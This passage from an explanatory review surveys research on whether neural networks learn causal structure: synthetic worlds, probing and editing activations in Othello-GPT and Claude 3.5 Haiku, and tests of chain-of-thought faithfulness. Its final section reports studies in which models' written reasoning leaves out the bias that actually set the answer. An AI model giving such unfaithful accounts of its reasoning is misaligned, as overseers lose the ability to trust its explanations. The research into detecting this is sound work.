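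## Training experiments on artificial worlds with known causes

A commercial model that scores perfectly on a question-and-answer test may have read something close to the answers during training. Researchers can rule this out by writing down the causal model of an invented world, generating all the text about it themselves and training a network on that text. They then know the right answer to every question and can keep particular facts out of the text. If the network still answers questions about those facts correctly, it must have inferred the answers. However, these worlds are small, and the text is much simpler than what people usually write.

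### Counterfactual answers from records of experiments

In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next token in text about 59,049 small systems they had invented. Each system has four variables. Each variable is the sum of a constant, the earlier variables multiplied by weights, and random noise with a variance of 0.1. A system has ten constants and weights in all, and each is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Every system has a four-letter name, such as ARTQ.

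Some lines of the training text contain data from a named system, listing which variables someone set (none, one or two) and the resulting values, including the noise. Other lines contain worked counterfactuals for a named system, with one or two observed values, up to two interventions, and the correct mean and standard deviation for each variable. For 1,000 randomly chosen systems, the training text contains data but no counterfactuals.

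Here is a system of the same kind with two variables:

- V₁ = U₁
- V₂ = 1 − V₁ + U₂

In one line of data, someone might set V₁ to 2.0 and get −1.3 for V₂. In another, they might set V₁ to −3.0 and get 4.2. Over many such lines the noise averages out, leaving V₂ = 1 − V₁. Now suppose V₁ was 0.5 and V₂ was 0.9. What would V₂ have been if someone had set V₁ to 2.0?

1. With V₁ at 0.5, the equation predicts 0.5 for V₂, so the noise U₂ must have been 0.4.
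2. We set V₁ to 2.0 and keep U₂ at 0.4.
3. V₂ would have been 1 − 2.0 + 0.4 = −0.6.

Anyone who skipped the first step would answer −1.0, which is the average result of the intervention.

On the 1,000 systems without worked counterfactuals, the network's predicted means were off by 0.016 on average, about the same as on the other systems (0.017). A network that always gave the average answer would have been off by 2.2. The network also can't have skipped the first step, because the observed values in the questions were random numbers between −5 and 5, often far from what the equations predict, and ignoring them would have caused large errors.

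Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network combined what it had learned about each system with a general procedure for answering counterfactual questions. This is probably right, and it contradicts the conjecture that a correct causal answer is always a fact from the training text. But the conclusion depends on the systems' names being arbitrary, as the paper describes them. If the names followed the order of the weights, the network could infer part of a system from its name alone. Withholding the data as well for some systems, and checking that the network then fails on them, would rule this out.

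Experiments do not in general determine counterfactuals, but the network could get them from experimental data here because the noise in this family of systems is always added to the result. Anyone who knows the equation and the values of a variable and its causes can therefore recover the noise by subtraction. The earlier example of a drug that saves half the patients and kills the rest does not have this form. The network was not given the form, but it could learn it from the worked counterfactuals for the other 58,049 systems.

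Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the causal model inside the network. They took the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, just after it had read a system's name and before it read a question. They trained linear classifiers to predict each of the system's weights and constants from these activations. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. At the best layer for each weight or constant, accuracy ranged from 100% for the constant in V₁ to 50% for the constant in V₄. The network's answers were much more accurate than this, so it must either store part of each system in a form that a linear classifier can't detect or compute that part later.

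They then altered the causal model of the system ARTQ, in which V₁ has no direct effect on V₂. They adjusted the network's activations until the classifier output a weight of 1 for that effect instead of 0, and asked a counterfactual question. The network's answers changed to the correct values for the altered system. The causal-structure hypothesis predicts this result, and other researchers have done similar experiments on networks trained on board games. But the short version of the paper works through only this one alteration, which was made in the third layer, where the classifier for that weight was right only 40% of the time. The network's correct answers about the withheld systems are stronger evidence.

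The text in this experiment resembles a laboratory notebook more than prose. Its vocabulary is mainly letters, variable names and numbers with one decimal place, and every line specifies which system it describes and whether each value was set or observed. Butkus and Kriegeskorte take their example of an intervention in ordinary writing from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice works out what she could do if a cake made her larger or smaller, eats it and grows. But Lewis Carroll does not label eating the cake as an intervention, and a reader has to know that the cake made her grow. Writers also make mistakes, leave out dull results and use several names for the same thing.

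### Mechanisms that do not join up

Results are less encouraging when the questions go beyond the family of systems in the training data. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, a study for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, fine-tunes existing language models on text about an invented world. The world has a known causal graph and its mechanisms are Boolean, so each variable is either true or false and follows a logical rule. For example, a tank might fill if the pump is running and the valve is open. The tests cover simple predictions and questions about association and intervention.

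The models learned individual mechanisms. They could also handle changed conditions if the fine-tuning data included some examples from those conditions. They had difficulty with chains of causes they had not seen together, with scenarios that had a new structure, and with applying what they had learned in one task to a related one. Such a model might learn that a switch starts a pump and that the pump fills a tank, but fail to predict that the switch fills the tank. The study concludes that the models had learned local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the whole.

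This is compatible with the success of Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network. Their withheld systems had the same number of variables and the same possible weights as tens of thousands of systems with worked counterfactuals, so the network never had to handle a new kind of structure. Someone would have to fine-tune a language model on a similar number of Boolean worlds to find out whether it struggles because it saw too few examples or because of how it learns.

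Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, attributes the difficulty to how networks learn. He argues that transformers trained on next-token prediction do not learn to rely only on causally relevant earlier tokens, however large the network or the dataset. For example, if the people who switch on a lamp in the training text usually wear red hats, a network may use the hat as well as the switch to predict whether the lamp is on, which would cause mistakes when people change their hats. Arpit proposes a modified training method and reports that it generalises to new conditions where the ordinary method does not, both in an artificial world and in a small trial with natural-language questions. If he is right, a network can answer Butkus and Kriegeskorte's questions perfectly and still depend on irrelevant words, since their test questions came from the same source as the training text.

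### Teaching the rules directly

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) taught a network rules about causes without giving it data on the variables. Their main example is transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. They trained a network with 67 million parameters from scratch on 175,000 examples. Each example consisted of the arrows in a graph, a question about whether one variable causes another, and the answer. The graphs were chains of three to six variables with names of one to three characters.

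The network then had to answer questions about longer chains, names of eight to ten characters, branching graphs, and chains whose arrows appeared in a different order. The table shows accuracy on a test that combined shuffled sentences, reversed arrows and, in some cases, longer chains, where guessing would score 50%.

| | 3 variables | 6 variables | 9 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained only on chains that run one way | 78% | 65% | 61% |
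| Small network, trained on a mix that included reversed arrows | 100% | 86% | 76% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 99% | 85% | 90% |

The variety of the training examples made a large difference. A network trained only on one-way chains could handle longer one-way chains but did badly when arrows changed direction. The method of encoding each token's position also mattered. On branching graphs with 12 variables, networks trained on the same mixed data reached 68% accuracy with one method and 52% with another.

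Vashishtha and colleagues go too far in describing completely reversed chains as a structure the network had not seen. The network reached 94% accuracy on reversed chains of six variables after training on one of two mixed training sets. They state that the other set contained about 12,000 completely reversed chains, and both sets were made in the same way, so the one that produced the 94% almost certainly contained some as well.

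They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of examples and tested it on Corr2Cause, a harder task that requires inferring causes from correlations. The rule transferred, but only slightly. The model's F1 score, which rewards finding the "yes" answers without raising false alarms, rose from 0.18 to 0.37, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4, but 72% of its "yes" answers were still wrong. Its overall accuracy was 70%. Judging from its scores, always answering no would have been right about 84% of the time.

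The small network learned to follow arrows from one variable to the next. The same training would work if the sentences said "is an ancestor of" instead of "causes", and Vashishtha and colleagues suggest using it for logical deduction in general. The training also teaches that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, which is sometimes false. A pinch of salt makes soup saltier, and very salty soup makes guests complain, but a pinch doesn't make them complain. The researchers exclude such cases by assumption. Since their network only has to follow arrows, it can reason correctly from causal statements without representing any mechanism. It is therefore a good illustration of why renaming variables is a weak test for causal structure.

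They suggest that GPT-4 may have learned such rules from examples scattered across the web. That seems plausible for transitivity, since people often chain causes together. It is less plausible for the rule that determines which variables become independent once we know others. GPT-4 scored between 52% and 62% on that rule when the graphs branched.

### When observations and experiments disagree

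Web text contains both correlations and reports of experiments, and the two can suggest opposite effects, as they would for the drug discussed earlier, which doctors prescribed more often to naturally resistant patients. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built artificial worlds with this conflict. In each, a hidden variable made X and Y negatively correlated, even though raising X raised Y. A small transformer received a few records from a world and had to predict Y after someone set X to various values.

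Xun trained separate networks for different kinds of records and tested each on the same 50 worlds:

| Records given to the network | Correct direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Four observations and two experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is expected, given the hidden common cause. The second row is more worrying, because those networks had experimental results and often followed the correlation anyway. Giving them four experiments instead of two did not help, but deleting the observations did. With four experiments in the prompt, a single observation did little harm, while four observations often reversed the answer. Asking about interventions more often during training made networks predict larger effects, but still in the wrong direction.

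The 41 correct answers in the last row are less impressive than they look, because X raised Y in every training world. A network that always predicted an increase would have scored 50 out of 50. When Xun tested the networks on questions adapted from CLadder, they predicted an increase almost every time, even where the true effect was a decrease. Xun then retrained the networks on worlds in which the direction varied at random. On worlds like those in training, the network that saw only experiments now predicted effects in the right direction and about three quarters of the correct size. This is better evidence that it had learned to use experiments. The network that also saw observations predicted almost no effect.

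A network with 0.93 billion parameters made the same kind of mistake. It got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds when given both kinds of record, compared with 3 of 50 when given only experiments. But even with only experiments, it predicted little or no effect in 33 of the 50 worlds, so it may have needed more training. Xun's explanation is that following the correlation usually gave the right answer, because only a few pairs of variables in each world had a hidden common cause. Training on web data rewards following correlations in much the same way.

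### Learning how to find a cause

The networks described so far learned facts about particular systems, or rules for reasoning from stated facts. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network can learn to discover causes by watching somebody else do it.

The simplest world has five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. An expert program first sets each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and measures what changes. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and takes the best action. The agent learned only by imitating records of the expert's actions. In those records, D never influenced E, even indirectly.

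Lampinen and colleagues then let the agent act in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. Suppose it sets D to 4 and E falls sharply. To make E large, it should then set D to −4, although no expert in its training data ever used D to change E. The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best possible choices more often than they matched those of simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had worked best so far or choosing the variable most correlated with E. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered, it also learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen an expert test.

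The agent needed to do its own experiments, and it did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues only let it watch a new system. It also needed varied examples. The original training data covered 1,277 graph structures. When trained on 428, the agent generalised less well, and when trained on 195, it did poorly and began to memorise the training cases.

Explanations helped in a harder world, in which the agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these dimensions, and it had to find out which dimension counted. In one experiment, the rewarded object in training was always unique in all three, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which one mattered. The researchers also trained some agents to predict explanations that mentioned shape, and others to predict explanations that mentioned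 texture. When different objects were later unique in each dimension, each agent chose according to the dimension mentioned in the explanations it had learned to predict.

Language can therefore settle a causal question that the rest of the data leave open. But the agents followed whichever explanation they had, so wrong explanations will lead to wrong answers.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. Its prompt contained four example games in which a dimension such as colour or shape mattered. It could then experiment and choose correctly in a game where texture mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. For each test, the researchers used games with the familiar dimensions to pick the best of ten prompts, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt rather than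 what it usually did.

Learning a causal fact and learning how to find one are useful in different situations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network has learned how thousands of named systems work, but it has no way to investigate a new one. Lampinen and colleagues' agent starts with no information about a new system and learns how it works by experimenting, so it is little use where it can't act. A language model that has learned about a disease only from text might be wrong about its cause and still be able to design the trial that would correct the error. These results don't show whether present-day agents do this well, since the artificial worlds had few variables and very few possible experiments.

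### From artificial worlds to the web

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network is a counterexample to the claim that predicting tokens can't produce a causal model that supports counterfactual reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues' agents are a counterexample to the claim that a learner who has never acted can't learn to experiment. Neither result shows whether training on web data produces these abilities, or in which subjects.

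The artificial text was unusually helpful for learning causal structure. Butkus and Kriegeskorte generated ten lines of data for every system in each of 300 rounds of training, and the worked counterfactuals were always correct. Web text covers a few subjects heavily and most mechanisms hardly at all, and nobody labels the wrong explanations. But the web is also far more varied than any of these training sets, and variety helped networks generalise in the experiments on chains and on graphs.

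The failures are just as hard to extrapolate. A small network, or a large one fine-tuned on a narrow set of stories, may fail at something that a large network learns from trillions of tokens. Vashishtha and colleagues' small network did much worse than GPT-4 on larger graphs, although it had trained only on causal rules.

Researchers could narrow the gap by making the artificial text worse step by step. Starting from Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment, they could remove the labels that separate setting a variable from observing it, give each system several names, include only surprising results or make one worked counterfactual in ten wrong. They could then see when the network stopped answering correctly about the withheld systems, which would indicate how clean text has to be.

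Until someone does this, the best guess is that causal structure is easiest to learn in subjects where people already write down what they changed and what happened. Programmers routinely post their code, the change they made, the result and an explanation. Writing about diet has fewer experiments and many more correlations, and its authors often disagree about the cause.

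## What is found inside trained networks

Two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. To find out how a network reaches its answers, researchers can try to read a variable from its activations, or change the variable and see what happens.

### Reading a variable and changing it

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations. For example, researchers could record a network's activations as it processes thousands of weather reports, train a probe to predict whether the air pressure was low, and test the probe on new reports. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about pressure.

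A probe that can recover a variable from a network's activations does not show that the network uses that variable. Activations are computed from the input, so they contain much information that has no effect on the output. A powerful probe may also compute the variable from that information even if the network does not. Researchers therefore often run the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, to see how much of the probe's success depends on the network's training.

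In an internal intervention, researchers change a network's activations so that a variable they represent takes a different value, then check whether the output changes as it should. This tests for an effect on the output, whereas a probe can only find a correlation inside the network, like the one between a barometer's needle and a storm.

Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any output. To be good evidence, an edit must produce the right new output and leave unrelated predictions unchanged. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to start the intended sequence of later predictions, and to have a different effect from random edits and edits aimed at the wrong variable. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy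 of the variable somewhere else.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known use of both methods concerns Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed several times since they were placed.

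Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network saw each game only as a list of squares, such as F4 and C5, with no rules, board or colours. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. Memorisation cannot explain this, because another network, trained without the quarter of all possible games that open on C5, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

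A probe could read the board from the activations. At the best layer it got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for a probe on an untrained network. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas predictions for the original board would have averaged 2.68.

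They repeated the test with altered boards that legal play cannot produce and found 0.06 errors per position, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is the stronger result because the network can't have matched these boards to positions from its training games. It must have applied something like the rule that connects a board to its legal moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores the board more simply than Li and colleagues had thought. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, had got more than 20% of squares wrong when trained to classify them as black, white or empty. They got as few as 0.4% wrong when trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour is the xor of whose disc it is and whose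 turn it is, which no weighted sum can compute. So a probe can fail because researchers chose the wrong variable. Using ownership instead of colour, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a fixed vector to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position.

From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. A simpler rule may be enough by then, since a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the network's internal representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors, so the network probably uses both the board and a simpler rule at once.

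In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) studied seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the same task and concluded that all seven had learned the board's layout, with very similar features.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network has learned the system behind them. In a hypothetical version of Connect Four, the grid has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players keep dropping discs until it is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue for testing more than the next move.

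They built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and took start and end points from records of taxi rides. They then generated three sets of directions, such as "north, east, east", and trained transformers on each. The first set used the shortest routes, the second used the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and the third used random walks. On new journeys, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

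Two measures in the table below are new. Compression tests whether the network allows the same further directions after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Distinction tests whether it finds the further directions possible from one place but not from another.

| Training routes | Next turn is valid | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
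|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first two networks were nearly always right about the next turn, and a probe could usually identify their current location. Yet they treated two routes to the same corner as if they led to different places. This matters when a driver has to leave the planned route. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another valid one, picked at random. The shortest-route network completed 69% of its journeys when each turn had a 1% chance of replacement, but only 8% when the chance was 10%.

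The network trained on random routes completed all of its journeys when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its turns, and 74% when they replaced three turns in four. But its routes also implied an impossible map. The researchers reconstructed the streets from 6,400 of these routes, adding a false street only when no real one fitted. The resulting map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need a flyover. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate gave a much more accurate map, so the network's errors were not just occasional random mistakes. A passenger would still care more about arriving than about the map, which displays the network's errors and is not something the researchers found inside it.

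The random-route network was also larger than the shortest-route network, with 1.5 billion parameters against 89 million, and had far more training data, but size does not explain the difference. The network trained on altered street lengths also had 1.5 billion parameters and did as badly as the small one. It had 1.7 billion tokens of training data, against 4.7 billion for the random-route network. The variety of the random routes is the more likely explanation. A driver who always takes the best route never makes a wrong turn, so that driver's directions never show how to recover from one. Random routes include every kind of turn, chosen by chance, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a drug.

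The same pattern appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Li and colleagues' networks. The network trained on random games did well and played almost perfectly after moves were forced on it. The network trained on championship games failed immediately, but it had also seen far fewer games, which may explain part of the difference.

These failures are consistent with the theorems about capable agents. A navigator that gets lost after a detour does not perform well enough to meet the theorems' conditions, so the theorems do not imply that it contains a map.

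### Orbits without a force law

A network might have a good model of a system but use it only for the task it was trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving trained networks a small amount of data from a new task and seeing how they generalised.

Their main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. His law also predicts the effects of changes, such as how a planet would move if the sun lost half its mass. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, describes this as the step from predicting what happens next to capturing the mechanism behind it.

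Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it on 1% of the true values for the force on each planet in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For comparison, they trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions every time.

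This comparison was not entirely fair, because the comparison model received the planet's mass directly, while the network had to infer it from a list of positions. Those positions contain very little information about the mass, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun. The force does depend on the planet's mass, so a network that had learned Newton's law perfectly could still have misjudged the force on an unfamiliar planet. But the missing masses explain only part of the failure, because such a network should still have predicted that the force weakens with the square of the distance, and most of the formulas do not include that relationship.

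The training task did little to make the network learn about forces. An undisturbed planet keeps to its ellipse, and a network can extend the ellipse without representing what holds the planet there. Records of planets nudged by rockets would have been more informative. Built-in assumptions can also help. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network recovered the law of gravity from orbits after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

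The same study also tested networks trained on Othello. The researchers gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on a few labelled games. A network that relied on the board would give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. Prior Othello training helped four of the five designs, but the transformer scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), no better than a transformer without that training (0.71). So a network that uses the board to predict moves may not use it when learning something new.

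In another test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board itself. The boards it produced were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. They conclude that the network recovered "enough of" the board for the original task. The network was trained on one million games, compared with 20 million for Othello-GPT, which may be why its boards were less accurate.

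### How training can find a hidden graph

Transformers learn which earlier tokens to use through attention, a component that combines information from those tokens according to the weight it gives each one. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that training can make these weights match a hidden graph.

In one task, most tokens in a sequence depend on one earlier token, called the parent. The positions of the parents are the same in every sequence, but the rule that connects a parent's value to its child's is new each time. The network is given a random final token and must predict what its child would be under the current rule. To do this, it has to find earlier parents with the same value and use their children's values, which requires matching each child to its parent.

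Suppose each token in a sequence is 0 or 1 and copies the token before it, its parent, with a 10% chance of error. The third token then matches the second 90% of the time and the first 82% of the time. Copying can lose information about earlier tokens but can't add any, so no earlier token is more informative than the parent. Nichani and colleagues show that this is why the training procedure increases the attention weight on the parent fastest. By the end of training, nearly all of each token's attention goes to its parent. The proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer and graphs with at most one parent per token. In experiments, networks also learned graphs with several parents per token, using a separate part of the attention layer for each parent.

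In this task the tokens are the whole system, so the graph really does describe what produces what. Text about the world differs in three ways:

- **Order.** A transformer attends only to earlier tokens, so it never has to decide which of two tokens is the cause. But writers often mention effects first. In "The storm came at six. The needle had fallen at noon", the words come in the opposite order to the events.
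- **Missing causes.** The task has no hidden common causes, but a text may mention the needle and the storm without the air pressure. Attention to "needle" will then grow.
- **Interventions.** The network finds parents by how informative they are, which is a correlation. Nothing in the task tests what would happen to the storm if someone moved the needle.

A transformer processes text partly by using a graph of which words help to predict which others. This graph can be entirely correct without being a causal model of what the text describes.

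### Variables inside large language models

Othello-GPT is tiny and has no other use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released to the public in October 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

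To find out, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from features, which are components that each become active for a recognisable idea, such as Texas. They traced which features affected which others, then tested these links in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unaffected, and the model no longer named a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

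The last result is hard to explain without an intermediate variable for the state, which a later step uses to find the capital. The model also had a direct shortcut from the question to the answer, so both explanations were partly right. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The experiment shows that such variables exist in a deployed model, but not how common they are. The relation in this example is also geographic rather than causal, since Dallas being in Texas doesn't cause Austin to be the capital.

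Researchers have since looked for information about causation in particular. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a model's activations on pairs of reversed questions, which might ask whether smoking causes cancer and whether cancer causes smoking. It concludes that models can encode the direction of causation and still fail to express it in a yes-or-no answer. If so, question-and-answer tests sometimes understate what a model has stored. But a model that had merely stored the sentence "smoking causes cancer" would also encode the direction, so this result does not show whether models learn causal structure or only causal language.

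A graph that first appears in the prompt is a better test, since the model can't have memorised it. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) studied how a language model predicts the next step in a long sequence generated from such a graph. Replacing late activations with those from a prompt about a different graph shifted the predictions towards that graph, including links that the original prompt had never shown. The activations therefore carried information about the graph that the model used. However, the prompt that supplied the activations may well have shown those links, so the result doesn't establish that the model can infer a link it hasn't been shown. Adding a single fixed vector, as Nanda and colleagues did for Othello, had a weaker effect on individual links.

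Other variables are easy to read but hard to change. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used a probe on activations near the end of an agent's written reasoning to predict how committed the agent was to its next action. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, although a baseline that used only length reached 0.64. Several kinds of edit failed to control the action reliably. The paper warns that this doesn't show the variable has no effect. No edit is known to work on this model, so the method may be at fault. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) argues that the gap has to do with timing, because representations become readable before they become causal.

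### A correct state without a correct map

A network can represent the current state of a system accurately and still lack a consistent model of the whole, so the evidence from Othello and taxi routes is compatible even though it seems to conflict. The shortest-route taxi network usually represented the right intersection in its activations and chose excellent turns on ordinary journeys. It could do this with separate rules that were each reliable on the routes where they had been useful but contradicted one another about the same street corner. Ordinary journeys would never reveal the contradictions, because they stay on familiar routes.

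Large language models can be inconsistent in a similar way. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave several of them seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the answer. But when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which clues could be added. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 21%. The models tested are long out of date, and someone should repeat the test with models that reason before they answer.

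The result about Dallas also leaves open whether the model uses one representation of the state for every question. Researchers could replace its representation of Texas with that of California in a hundred questions about Dallas, such as which governor its residents elect, which ocean is nearest and whose laws apply there. The model would have a single representation that it uses for all of them if the answers changed together, but if only the capital changed, it would have a variable for one kind of question and answer the others in some other way.

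Even full consistency would not amount to causal structure. None of these experiments tests whether a network stops treating a sign as evidence once someone has set the sign by hand. Butkus and Kriegeskorte came closest when they edited an effect inside their network, but that was a single example in an artificial world. Passing such a test on an unfamiliar system would be much better evidence that a large model has learned causal structure than finding another variable that a probe can read.

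## Whether written reasoning causes the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read and edit this text much more easily than a network's activations. The written steps may be part of how the model works out its answer, or, if it would have given the same answer without them, they may only imitate the way people explain such answers.

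### Three possible graphs

Suppose we ask a model whether holding up a barometer's needle would prevent a storm. It writes that air pressure drives both the needle and the storm, and then answers no. Three graphs could connect the question, the reasoning and the answer:

- Chain (Question → Reasoning → Answer). The question affects the answer only through the written steps.
- Common cause (Reasoning ← Question → Answer). The model gets the answer directly from the question and writes steps to go with it, so changing the steps would not change the answer.
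- Both at once. The answer depends on the written steps and also directly on the question.

A transformer can attend to both the question and its own steps when it produces an answer, so its design allows all three graphs. Researchers can't tell from a transcript which graph is right, because any of them could produce sensible steps followed by a matching answer. They have to intervene, either by editing the steps while keeping the prompt the same or by editing the prompt while keeping the steps the same.

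### Early tests

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, wrote prompts whose worked examples favoured a particular answer, for instance by making (A) the correct option every time. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report that the model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning explained them in some other way, without mentioning the examples.

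The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as a test that rejects the plain chain, since something affected the answer without appearing in the reasoning. But the bias may have changed which steps the model wrote, and those steps may have produced the answer. A manager who dislikes an applicant might list only the faults in the applicant's CV, without mentioning the dislike, and reject him because of that list. To test this, researchers could copy the biased reasoning into a prompt without the biased examples. If the model still gave the wrong answer, the bias would be acting through the written steps.

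Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, edited the reasoning of a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another they replaced a sentence with a mistaken one and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the figures to get the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

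The model's answers depended on its written reasoning much more in some subjects than in others. Reasoning changed the answer on fewer than 10% of school science questions but on more than 60% of algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering directly, so the extra tokens alone did not help. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests the wording did not carry hidden information.

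Lanham and colleagues also measured how often reasoning changed the answers of models of different sizes. On most tasks, it did so more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for the largest one, perhaps because the largest one could already answer without it. This measure is flawed because the answers of a weak model that always picks option (A) will also appear not to depend on its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) corrected for such preferences and found that the corrected measure tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), so it may mostly reflect how often a model gets the question right.

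### Choosing between the graphs

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) intervened on both the instructions and the reasoning in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (originally titled "LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Are Non-Causal Reasoners"). To test whether the reasoning steps affect the answer, they replaced the steps with a correct solution, or corrupted them by changing numbers at random or negating statements. To test whether the instructions affect the answer directly, they kept the steps fixed and reworded the instructions, for example by asking the model to act as a detective instead of a maths teacher. They also added "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer.

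GPT-3.5's results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, clearly fitted a causal chain. It got 74% right with its own steps, 100% with correct steps and 2% with corrupted ones, while the wrong suggestion made no difference. Results on six-digit addition fitted the common-cause graph. Corrupting the steps lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, but the wrong suggestion lowered it to 23% with the steps unchanged.

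Across four models and six tasks, Bao and colleagues found four chains, five common causes and ten cases of both at once. In the remaining five, which they call isolation, neither kind of intervention had a clear effect. The table shows their results for GPT-4.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Graph | Wrong steps, right answer | Right steps, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
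| Six-digit addition | 99.6% | 99.8% | Common cause | 74% | 0% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 70% | 69% | Isolation | 7% | 0% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 70% | 69% | Isolation | 1% | 0% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 55% | 71% | Both | 6% | 0% |
| Three-digit multiplication | 49% | 82% | Chain | 1% | 17% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 50% | 95% | Chain | 0% | 0% |

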